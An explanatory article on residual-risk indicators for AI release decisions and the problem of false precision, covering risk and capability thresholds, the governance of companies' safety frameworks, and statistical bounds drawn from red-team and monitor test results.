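# Residual-risk indicators for boards and executives, and the problem of false precision

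## What a residual-risk indicator is and what false precision means

A residual-risk indicator is a short statement, written for decision-makers, of the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. It may be a word ("moderate"), a colour, a score, a number or a range. For an AI system, the readers are typically a board of directors or a chief executive, who must decide whether to approve, restrict or stop the system. The indicator is based on test results, expert judgements and assumptions that its readers may never see.

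False precision means presenting a risk as more exactly or more certainly known than the evidence allows. It makes a residual-risk indicator misleading, and it is hard to catch because a company can do it with honest calculations and correct figures.

### Residual risk, inherent risk and who accepts the remainder

ISO 31073, the risk vocabulary of the international standards body ISO, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces the vocabulary unchanged. Treatment is any step that modifies a risk, such as dropping the activity, removing the source of harm, making the harm less likely or less severe, or sharing the loss with an insurer. For an AI product, treatment would include filters on what users can ask, limits on who gets access, and monitoring after release.

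According to two notes in the vocabulary, residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified, and controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". So residual risk is wider than the list of known remaining risks, and it includes the risk left when safeguards work less well than their designers believe. An indicator can cover only what someone assessed. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that if analysts leave a risk off the list at the start, the later analysis will not include it.

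Inherent risk is the risk that would exist without safeguards. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common definition from COSO, a US committee that writes guidance on managing risk across a whole enterprise. COSO defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation faces when its managers have done nothing specific to change its severity. Most businesses can only imagine this situation. Testers of an AI model can come closer to it by switching off the filters, but if the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, that safeguard remains. Companies may also disagree about whether to count such training as a safeguard or as part of the model.

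COSO also distinguishes target residual risk, the amount an organisation is willing to take on to pursue its objectives, from actual residual risk, the amount left after management has acted. The actual amount should not exceed the target. On a slide, "residual risk: low" could refer to either one.

Sources also differ on whether residual risk should account for controls that are not yet in place. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* gives three definitions from different publications, one of which includes only the risk that remains after risk responses "have been documented and performed". Quinn and colleagues advise analysts to consider both existing and planned controls when estimating likelihood and impact. Either practice is defensible, but the board should know if a "low" rating depends on a monitoring system due next spring, because that rating is partly a forecast about the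 company's engineering schedule.

On who accepts residual risk, ISO's definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describe a risk owner as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk, and risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". US federal agencies have a formal post for this, the *authorizing official*, who, according to NIST's glossary, can formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. In the process that Quinn and colleagues set out for enterprises generally, risk officers record the residual risk, compare it with the limits that senior leaders have set and propose further steps; senior management makes the final decision. For AI, NIST assigns responsibility for decisions about development and deployment risks to an organisation's executive leadership.

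The analysts who produce the indicator therefore do not own the decision, and those who do may not bear the harm. *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST's risk-management framework for AI, adopts the ISO definition of residual risk and adds that such risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities".

### Why a board gets a compressed measure

Quinn and colleagues describe how risk information reaches senior leaders. Each important system has a risk register, a table that lists every risk with its likelihood, its impact, the response to it and the risk left after that response. Managers merge the registers of many systems, make the entries comparable and rank them. Senior leaders receive a risk profile, which the US Office of Management and Budget defines as a prioritised inventory of the most significant risks rather than a complete one.

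Indicators leave out so much for practical reasons. Directors have little time, and an AI release may be one item on a long agenda. A corporate board also has to compare different kinds of risk (cyber, market, operational, labour and geopolitical) and divide money among them. Board members and top corporate officers must also answer for the result, because they have fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in the organisation's interest) that nobody lower down has in the same form. A director who received the entire test record would have to summarise it herself, knowing less than the people who ran the tests.

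Some practitioners object to the idea of a residual-risk indicator. A security specialist at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI systems, writes that "residual risk is not a single number" and calls it a curve to track over time. This is an opinion from a vendor that sells testing, but residual risk does change over time, because attackers learn and models change. Still, a board votes on a particular day, and someone has to tell it what the residual risk is on that day.

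The stronger concern is that the reasoning behind an indicator gets lost on its way to executives and the board. NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game their measures of AI risk, and can come to rely on them in unexpected ways. A longer document, such as a safety case, can hold the missing reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The indicator must still represent that document fairly when read alone, because some directors will read nothing else.

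### Probability, severity and two kinds of uncertainty

A risk has two parts, probability and severity. Probability is the chance that the harmful event happens, expressed as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Severity is how bad the event would be. ISO prefers the terms "likelihood", which can be described in words or numbers, and "consequence". It calls the combination of the two the "level of risk".

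A probability means little without a period or a number of uses. A one-in-a-hundred chance per year is modest for many kinds of failure, but the same chance per conversation means about ten thousand failures in a product that handles a million conversations. Severity also varies, since the same hazard can produce small losses often and enormous ones rarely. Quinn and colleagues show one way to capture this range, using a curve that gives the chance of losing at least a given amount. Their imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

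Probability estimates are uncertain in two different ways. One is sampling uncertainty, which comes from running a limited number of tests. Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fail every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so the testers can exclude rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This 1% is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the test results do not exclude at that confidence level. With 3,000 attempts and no successes, the bound falls to about 0.1%.

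Systematic uncertainty is doubt about whether the tests, the assumptions or the model represent the real situation. If company staff made all 300 attempts in English and spent one afternoon on each, the result is weak evidence about a patient attacker who writes in another language. Running 3,000 more attempts of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty. NIST notes that risk measurements from a laboratory or controlled environment may differ from the risks that emerge in real-world use. The upper bound does not account for that difference. Nobody can calculate the size of the difference from the number of tests, so someone has to judge it.

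Many indicators use an ordinal scale instead of rates. An ordinal scale has ranked categories, such as low, medium and high, with no defined distances between them. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 does not define those distances. Quinn and colleagues quote an older NIST description of such scales as having numbers "whose values and meanings are not maintained in other contexts". A 4 from one company may therefore mean something entirely different from a 4 from another. Quinn and colleagues still regard the scales as useful for communicating with decision-makers and for comparisons within one scale, which is fair.

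### Four forms of false precision

The simplest form of false precision is reporting too many digits. For example, three experts might guess that the chance of a serious incident in the first year is 1%, 2% and 7%, and the board might then be given a figure of 3.33%. The average is correct, but the decimals come from dividing by three and give a director no information about incidents. The figure also leaves out the sevenfold disagreement among the experts.

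False precision is harder to spot in a narrow range that counts only sampling uncertainty, because giving a range seems candid. For example, a company might report that "between 0.1% and 0.4% of harmful requests get through" because 10 of 5,000 prompts written by its own staff did. That is a sound 95% interval for prompts of that kind, but it leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the public's harmful requests get through at the same rate. More testing of the same kind will narrow the range and make it seem more certain without adding any knowledge about real users.

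Sometimes a residual-risk indicator involves no calculation and is only an undefined label that looks exact because it sits on a scale. An example is "Residual risk: level 3 of 5" when nobody has written down what separates a 3 from a 4. Drata, a seller of compliance software, gives "20/25 (Critical)" as a sample score for inherent risk, in a comparison that also lists boards among the users of residual-risk ratings. Unless a company using such a score has written down what a 20 means, a director learns no more from the number than from the word "Critical".

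Another form of false precision is arithmetic on ranks. Suppose two systems are rated for two harms on a five-level scale, and system A receives 3 and 3 while system B receives 1 and 4. A report might conclude that A is riskier because its average is 3.0 and B's is 2.5. But an ordinal scale defines only the order of its levels, not the distances between them, so the five levels could equally be numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A's ratings would then become 4 and 4, with an average of 4, and B's would become 1 and 8, with an average of 4.5. B would now rank as riskier only because the numerals changed. Composite scores that average or multiply such ratings have the same problem.

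False precision is a different fault from optimism. NIST lists overconfidence among the biases that distort risk estimates, and gives the example of a firm whose estimate is too low because it is convinced that its users are too smart to fall for a phishing email. An estimate can be high and still be falsely precise if the evidence would also have supported half or double that figure.

### Wording that no outcome could contradict

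A writer who distrusts decimals may instead write sentences like "Some residual risk remains and management will continue to monitor it." That sentence will be true whether or not there is a disaster in the following year, so a director cannot use it to decide anything, and nobody can hold the writer to it afterwards.

Quinn and colleagues give a broad and a narrow statement about email service. Under the broad one, service must be available "during the large majority of a 24-hour period". Under the narrow one, it must not stop for more than five minutes during core hours. A six-hour outage leaves 18 hours of service, and people could disagree about whether that is a large majority. A six-minute outage at ten in the morning clearly breaches the narrow statement. Quinn and colleagues intend the broad statement to express a general attitude and the narrow one to make it usable, so problems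 arise when the board receives only the broad kind.

A range can be wide without being vague. The estimate "somewhere between 1% and 10% in the first year, on expert judgement alone" is openly imprecise, but it can still be tested against results. One incident would not refute it. If a company gives that range for thirty releases, however, and ten of them lead to serious incidents in the first year, the board can see that the forecasts were wrong.

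### One line on a slide

Suppose the only risk information on a slide about a new AI product is "residual risk 2.4 out of 5". From that line a director cannot learn:

- which harm the figure is about, and who would suffer it;
- whether the harm is likely and small, or unlikely and grave;
- what period or how many uses it covers;
- what a 2 or a 3 means in words;
- whether the safeguards behind it are running or only planned;
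- how many tests the company ran, and what failure rate they leave open;
- whether those tests resembled real use;
- whether 2.4 is above or below the level at which the company had meant to stop.

A five-level scale has no 2.4 on it, so the figure is most likely an average. Ratings of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for five harms average 2.4, but so do ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5, which put one harm at the top of the scale.

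## Fixing the decision, the threshold and the recipient before choosing a measure

Nobody had told the directors what would have changed if that slide had shown a figure other than "2.4 out of 5", and better arithmetic would not have fixed this. If the company would have released the product at either 1.5 or 3.5, the directors had no use for the number. If it would have stopped the release at 2.5, it mattered whether the analysts could tell a 2.4 from a 2.5. Work on an indicator should therefore start with the decision. Before the test results come in, someone should write down which options are open, what level of risk separates one from the next, and who chooses.

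### How the options set the precision

From here on, an invented product, the example release, illustrates each step. A company has built an AI assistant that writes and runs code, and wants to sell it to the public. The company's main worry is that a criminal will use the assistant to break into an organisation's computers and cause losses of at least $1 million. It has trained the model to refuse such requests and added filters that block them. Its testers have tried 300 times to get past these safeguards and failed every time.

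The board can release the assistant to the public, release it only to business customers whose identity the company has checked, delay it until the safeguards are better, or ask for more evidence. Before it sees any estimate, the board sets two limits on the chance of at least one such break-in during the first year of a public release. Below 0.5%, the public release goes ahead. Between 0.5% and 5%, only checked customers get the assistant, and the analysts estimate the risk again for that smaller release. Above 5%, the company delays the release.

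These limits determine how precise the analysts' estimate has to be. A range of 0.04% to 0.4% is precise enough, even though the top is ten times the bottom, because every value in it is below 0.5% and so leads to a public release. Spending months narrowing it would not change the board's decision. A tenfold range from 8% to 80% is also sufficient, because the company delays at either end.

A range such as 0.1% to 1% is difficult because the lower limit falls inside it, and its midpoint can be calculated in more than one way. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is 0.55%, which is above the limit. The geometric mean, which is about 3.2 times the bottom of the range and smaller than the top by the same factor, is about 0.32%, which is below the limit. If the analyst reported only a midpoint, the choice of average would determine whether the product was released to the public.

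A board can avoid this by deciding in advance to use the top of the range, which here means checked customers only. It can also ask for more evidence, if that evidence could move the range to one side of the limit. More attempts by the testers would reduce only the sampling uncertainty, so if the range is wide because nobody knows how many criminals will try, the board will face the same decision a month later.

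A decision rule should account for caution only once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats caution as part of setting the limit, so a decision-maker who fears a wrongful release more than a needless delay sets a lower limit. If a board has already lowered its limit for this reason and then compares it with the top of the range of risk estimates, it counts the same concern twice.

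The limit also needs a scope, because the same percentage can permit very different amounts of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite US rocket launches. Regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. A company that applies a 0.5% limit to each of five harms has accepted up to about 2.5% in total, perhaps without its board noticing.

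Criminals break into computers without any help from AI, so the limit for the example release has to refer to the additional break-ins it would cause, known as its marginal risk. It is unclear whether the baseline for this comparison should include competitors' AI systems. Koessler and colleagues warn that if it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

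The 0.5% limit is a risk threshold because it states a probability and a severity. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead. For the example release, a capability threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. If the model has that ability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before the release.

The capability threshold and the risk threshold need different evidence. Testers can check the capability threshold by switching off the filters and seeing whether the model can break into a practice network. Analysts need that result for the risk threshold too, but they also need to know several things that mostly can't be observed before release, including how many criminals will want to use the assistant, how many will get past the safeguards, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether the criminals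 would have succeeded without the assistant.

Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Many industries use two limits, as the example board does. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and between the two the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But regulators disagree widely about where to set the limits. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. Frontier AI also has few past incidents and lacks the good statistics that aviation has, so its risk estimates have to come mostly from modelling and expert judgement.

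Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded that a company should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. It first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding about a model. Risk estimates may still inform the decision without settling it. For instance, if an estimate crosses the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board, which could hold a veto.

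Their main reason was that capability test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They also feared that a company eager to release could exploit the uncertainty to produce the estimate it wanted, "with an added veneer of plausibility". But fixing a risk threshold in advance makes it harder to declare any estimate acceptable afterwards. A risk threshold also puts different harms on one scale. If a company sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, it may unintentionally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other.

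Experience since 2024 has weakened part of this case. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the same centre, Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026 was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold. Reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Koessler and colleagues feared the same incentive with risk estimates, but here it applied to capability tests.

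Capability thresholds are also less precise than they look. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February and writes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For the most part, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it attaches no probability to "significantly".

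If a model falls clearly short of the capability threshold, that result nearly settles the decision, and an unreliable probability estimate would add little. Once a model is past the threshold, the decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which a capability test with the filters off cannot show. The board then needs an estimate of residual risk and a limit set in advance, because without a limit its judgment of the estimate will depend on its mood that day. This gives risk thresholds a larger role than Koessler and colleagues were willing to give them in 2024. The estimate will be rough, but a tenfold range is sometimes precise enough for the decision.

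### Who approves and who is told

Companies differ in whether their boards decide about a model or learn of the decision afterwards. At Anthropic, staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. They analyse the risk that remains from each threat after the company's safeguards, assess the risk overall and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report and make the final decision on whether it is adequate and how it affects development and release. They then share the report, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

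The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its systems pose relatively little risk once one allows for the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Every company could use this argument to excuse itself by pointing at the others, so it makes sense to send such cases to the board. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose approval is otherwise enough, may have a say in that judgement, because the officer's duties include judgement calls on interpreting the policy.

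Risk Reports also do not coincide with product releases. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model, but the policy's approval and notification steps are tied to Risk Reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, and describe such commitments as relatively undemanding. Sign-off would change what directors need from an indicator, because a board voting on a release needs the estimate compared with the limit, while a board informed afterwards mainly needs to know whether management kept within the limit and what has changed since the last report.

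Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, provide the fullest comparison of the other large developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A safety framework is the document in which a company describes how it will handle catastrophic risks. The arrangements below come from the frameworks graded for that comparison in 2025.

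OpenAI used two capability thresholds, High and Critical, although Koessler and colleagues point out that its 2023 framework called them "risk thresholds". Staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its planned safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these reports, assessed the residual risk and made recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who could also decide without the group. A safety committee of the board could demand information and review decisions, and the board could reverse them. On paper, this gave OpenAI's directors more power over a particular release than Anthropic's directors ordinarily have.

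Google DeepMind involved several internal councils in risk decisions. It did not make clear whether the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review its framework advise or oversee, and Stelling and colleagues found no board committee overseeing these decisions. Meta mentioned a specific leadership team and clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed. However, its threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This depends on what other tools already make possible, so the absolute risk from Meta's models could rise without crossing the threshold.

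### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Each company received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

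One criterion bears directly on residual-risk indicators. To score highly on it, a company had to set out what risk information its senior managers and board regularly receive, in what format and how often. The table gives these scores alongside the overall results and the scores on two related criteria.

| Company | Overall score | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Risk reporting to management and board | Oversight by a board committee |
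|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
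| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most companies had written down how they decide whether to go ahead, but far fewer had written down what information the people at the top see before deciding. Naver is the oddest case. It earned 90% for having its board or risk committee make the final decision, but it described almost nothing of the information the directors would use. Amazon did roughly the reverse. It named the executives who must be told of any result above its capability threshold, but earned nothing for board oversight.

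The thresholds were weaker still. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and all scored 0% on stating that tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Judging by their frameworks, these companies had not said how much risk is too much, which was the first step that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

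Stelling and colleagues state most of the study's limits themselves. They graded published documents, so a company with good habits and a thin document scores badly, and one that ignores its own promises can score well. They checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The grades for Anthropic cover version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the 2026 rewrite.

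The overall scores are also weighted averages of ranked categories and have the usual weakness of such composites. Coverage of known risks counts for 5% of the total, so changing one judgement from "partially" to "moderately" addressed moves a company by 1.25 points, which is more than the published gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporting to management and the board counts for less than 1%. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is too large to be explained by scoring choices like these, but the order of companies with similar scores means little. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas this study puts Meta slightly ahead. The SaferAI researchers attribute the difference to their narrower focus on written commitments.

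### What laws and pledges require

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Many have since chosen capabilities, and no law described here requires them to state a probability.

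The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which commits it to giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Williams and Freund write that the code also provides for "Safety and Security Reports", which appear broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

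For high-risk AI systems, a separate class, the Act requires providers to take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted by Koessler and colleagues). The clause gives no number and does not specify who judges, so a provider applying it has to decide both what level of risk is acceptable and who makes that judgment.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models that they use only internally. It also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund note. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine may discourage companies from publishing precise limits, because the state can check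 a limit such as "no more than 0.5% in the first year" much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A board can still set a precise limit for its own use, whatever the public document contains.

The same term may also mean different things in different documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense of the most severe harms, while a separate compliance framework handles the statutory definition in SB 53. A director there could read "catastrophic risk: low" in two documents that refer to different thresholds. The indicator should therefore name its threshold and the document that defines it.

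## What test results can and cannot say about the remaining risk

Once the board in the example release has set its limits, it can ask what the tests found. Fifteen red-teamers, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses, each made 20 attempts to get past the coding assistant's safeguards, and all 300 attempts failed. The company also has a monitor, a program that reads transcripts of conversations and flags harmful ones for staff. Testers planted 200 harmful transcripts, and the monitor flagged 188 of them.

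A slide could accurately report these results as "attack success 0%, detection 94%", but those figures describe only the 500 tests, and the board is deciding about future conversations. Analysts can calculate the sampling uncertainty in these results, but they have to use judgment to assess the systematic uncertainty.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

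(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts the bound is 0.99%, or about 1.0%.

Analysts often use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event never happens in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when the rate p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The shortcut gives a bound of 1% for 300 trials and 15% for 20 trials. The exact formula gives 13.9% for 20 trials, so the shortcut is slightly cautious.

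Statistical software may report about 1.2% for the same 300 attempts, usually because it calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% rather than a 5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate. Both figures are correct, but a company that switches between them from one report to the next will seem to have become safer or riskier when nothing has changed.

The most common error bar fails when the observed rate is zero. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The error bar's width depends on the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. When p̂ is zero, so is the standard error, and the analyst reports "0% ± 0%". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this problem and show by simulation that the method is also unreliable when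 the observed rate is not zero. They chose 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 artificial test results for each at four sample sizes, and counted how often the error bars contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

A director cannot compare the 1.0% bound with the board's 0.5% limit, because the bound applies to a single attempt and the limit applies to a whole year of use by an unknown number of criminals. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If each had a 0.01% chance, that figure would be about 1%.

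### The monitor's missed transcripts

The monitor caught 94% of the planted transcripts. The ordinary error bar would be 90.7% to 97.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising.

For example, if the true detection rate were 89.8%, the standard error for 200 transcripts would be about 2.1 points, and the observed 94% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate, which is the limit for a 95% interval. If the true rate were 96.5%, the standard error would be only 1.3 points, and 94% would be about 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. The Wilson interval is therefore 89.8% to 96.5%. It extends further below 94% than above it because results vary less from sample to sample when the true rate is close to 100%.

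Missed transcripts matter more for residual risk than caught ones, and the same interval looks much wider when the analyst reports it as a miss rate. The monitor misses between 3.5% and 10.2% of transcripts like these, so the highest rate in the interval is almost three times the lowest. A director who reads "about 90% to 97% caught" may not notice that difference.

All 200 planted transcripts were harmful, so the test did not measure false alarms. If the monitor flags thousands of harmless conversations a day, staff may overlook the real cases among them. An analyst also cannot simply multiply the monitor's miss rate by the bound on successful attacks, because conversations that get past the safeguards may be more likely than others to get past the monitor.

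### How related attempts weaken the result

The 1.0% bound assumes that the 300 attempts were independent, which is unlikely when 15 people made 20 each. A tester who knows three tricks will probably spend most of her attempts on variations of them, and safeguards that stop one variation will often stop the others. Her last ten failed attempts then add little to what the company learned from her first ten.

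Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it by dividing the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. For attempts grouped by tester, ρ is 0 if one tester's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if all of a tester's attempts end the same way.

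At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect for the example release is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 300 attempts then provide as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 6.5%.

| Assumed correlation between one tester's attempts | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.5% |
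| 0.5 | 29 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 15 | 18.1% |

These bounds are approximate and tend to be conservative. A more detailed model, the beta-binomial, lets each tester have a different success rate. With the same correlation of 0.3, its bound is about 3.4%. So even when analysts agree on the correlation, the bound can change by a factor of two depending on how they model it.

The analysts also have to assume a value for the correlation, because estimating it would require seeing whether successes cluster among certain testers, and there were no successes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that widens the standard error for grouped questions by adding up how far the scores in each group deviate together from the overall average. When every score is zero, every deviation is zero, so the formula again produces a standard error of zero. An earlier round of testing in which some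 attacks succeeded could suggest a value for the correlation, if the testers worked in a similar way.

The analysts can make such a check with the monitor's 12 misses. If 10 of them came from transcripts that one person wrote, or that described the same kind of attack, the analysts would know that the 200 transcripts were not independent, and they could widen the interval.

Grouping can have a large effect. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated standard errors with and without the correction for Anthropic models on three public tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, this is roughly like having a ninth as many questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of mathematics problems translated into many languages, but only 1.10 on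 another reading test, so no fixed correction would have suited all three.

Because attempts are grouped by tester, recruiting more testers lowers the bound far more than asking the same testers for more attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, ten times as many attempts by the same 15 people would lower the bound only from 6.5% to 5.9%. Having 30 people make 10 attempts each would lower it to 3.6% with no increase in total attempts. A company that reports only the number of attempts hides this difference. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of groups next to the number of questions.

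### Failures too rare for testing

To show that fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 would succeed, the company would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success, by the rule of three. At an hour each, that is about 15 years of work for one full-time tester. If one attempt succeeded, the company would need about 47,000 attempts in total.

Automated prompts are much cheaper, and a company can run very large numbers of them. But *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that even large automated tests lose statistical power when harms are rare. Kaur, who works at a company that sells security products, asks how far a clean result should shift a reader's belief between two possible harm rates, one half the other. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a clean result under each rate.

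By the same calculation, 300 clean attempts in the example release are 4.5 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5% as they are if it is 1%, so the tests help tell those rates apart. They are only 1.16 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which should hardly change anyone's opinion about which rate is true. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 100,000 independent prompts cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A new scoring method can get round this limit only by detecting harms that the old method missed.

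Safety tests can still be informative under Kaur's conclusion. If testers never see a harm that they should have seen several times at a given rate, they have strong evidence that the true rate is lower.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a paper from September 2026, notes that red teaming can find an input that causes a failure without establishing how often the model fails. The paper belongs to a line of research that tries to estimate the frequency of rare failures without running enormous numbers of ordinary tests. If such methods prove reliable, they would relax the 30,000-trial requirement, but they would require further assumptions.

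Engineers had this argument about software long before there were AI assistants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what anyone can conclude from a period of perfect operation. They took an observer who knows nothing about the program in advance, and assumed that failures come at random at a constant rate. If the program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

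t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. Applied to the example release, with attempts in place of hours, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 300 attempts would all fail, and about a 9% chance that the next 3,000 would. This may be too pessimistic for a product whose developers had good reasons to expect it to hold up, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong those reasons would have to be. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to be able to expect a million hours without a failure must already expect roughly a million before the test begins.

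Experience with earlier products does not justify a belief that strong. Littlewood and Strigini use a simple formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases, a company would estimate a 6 in 7 chance that the sixth is safe. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that all releases are equally difficult, and a new AI model is often more capable than the last one.

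Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take in the most demanding cases. They considered a system, such as a flight control computer, whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and about 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

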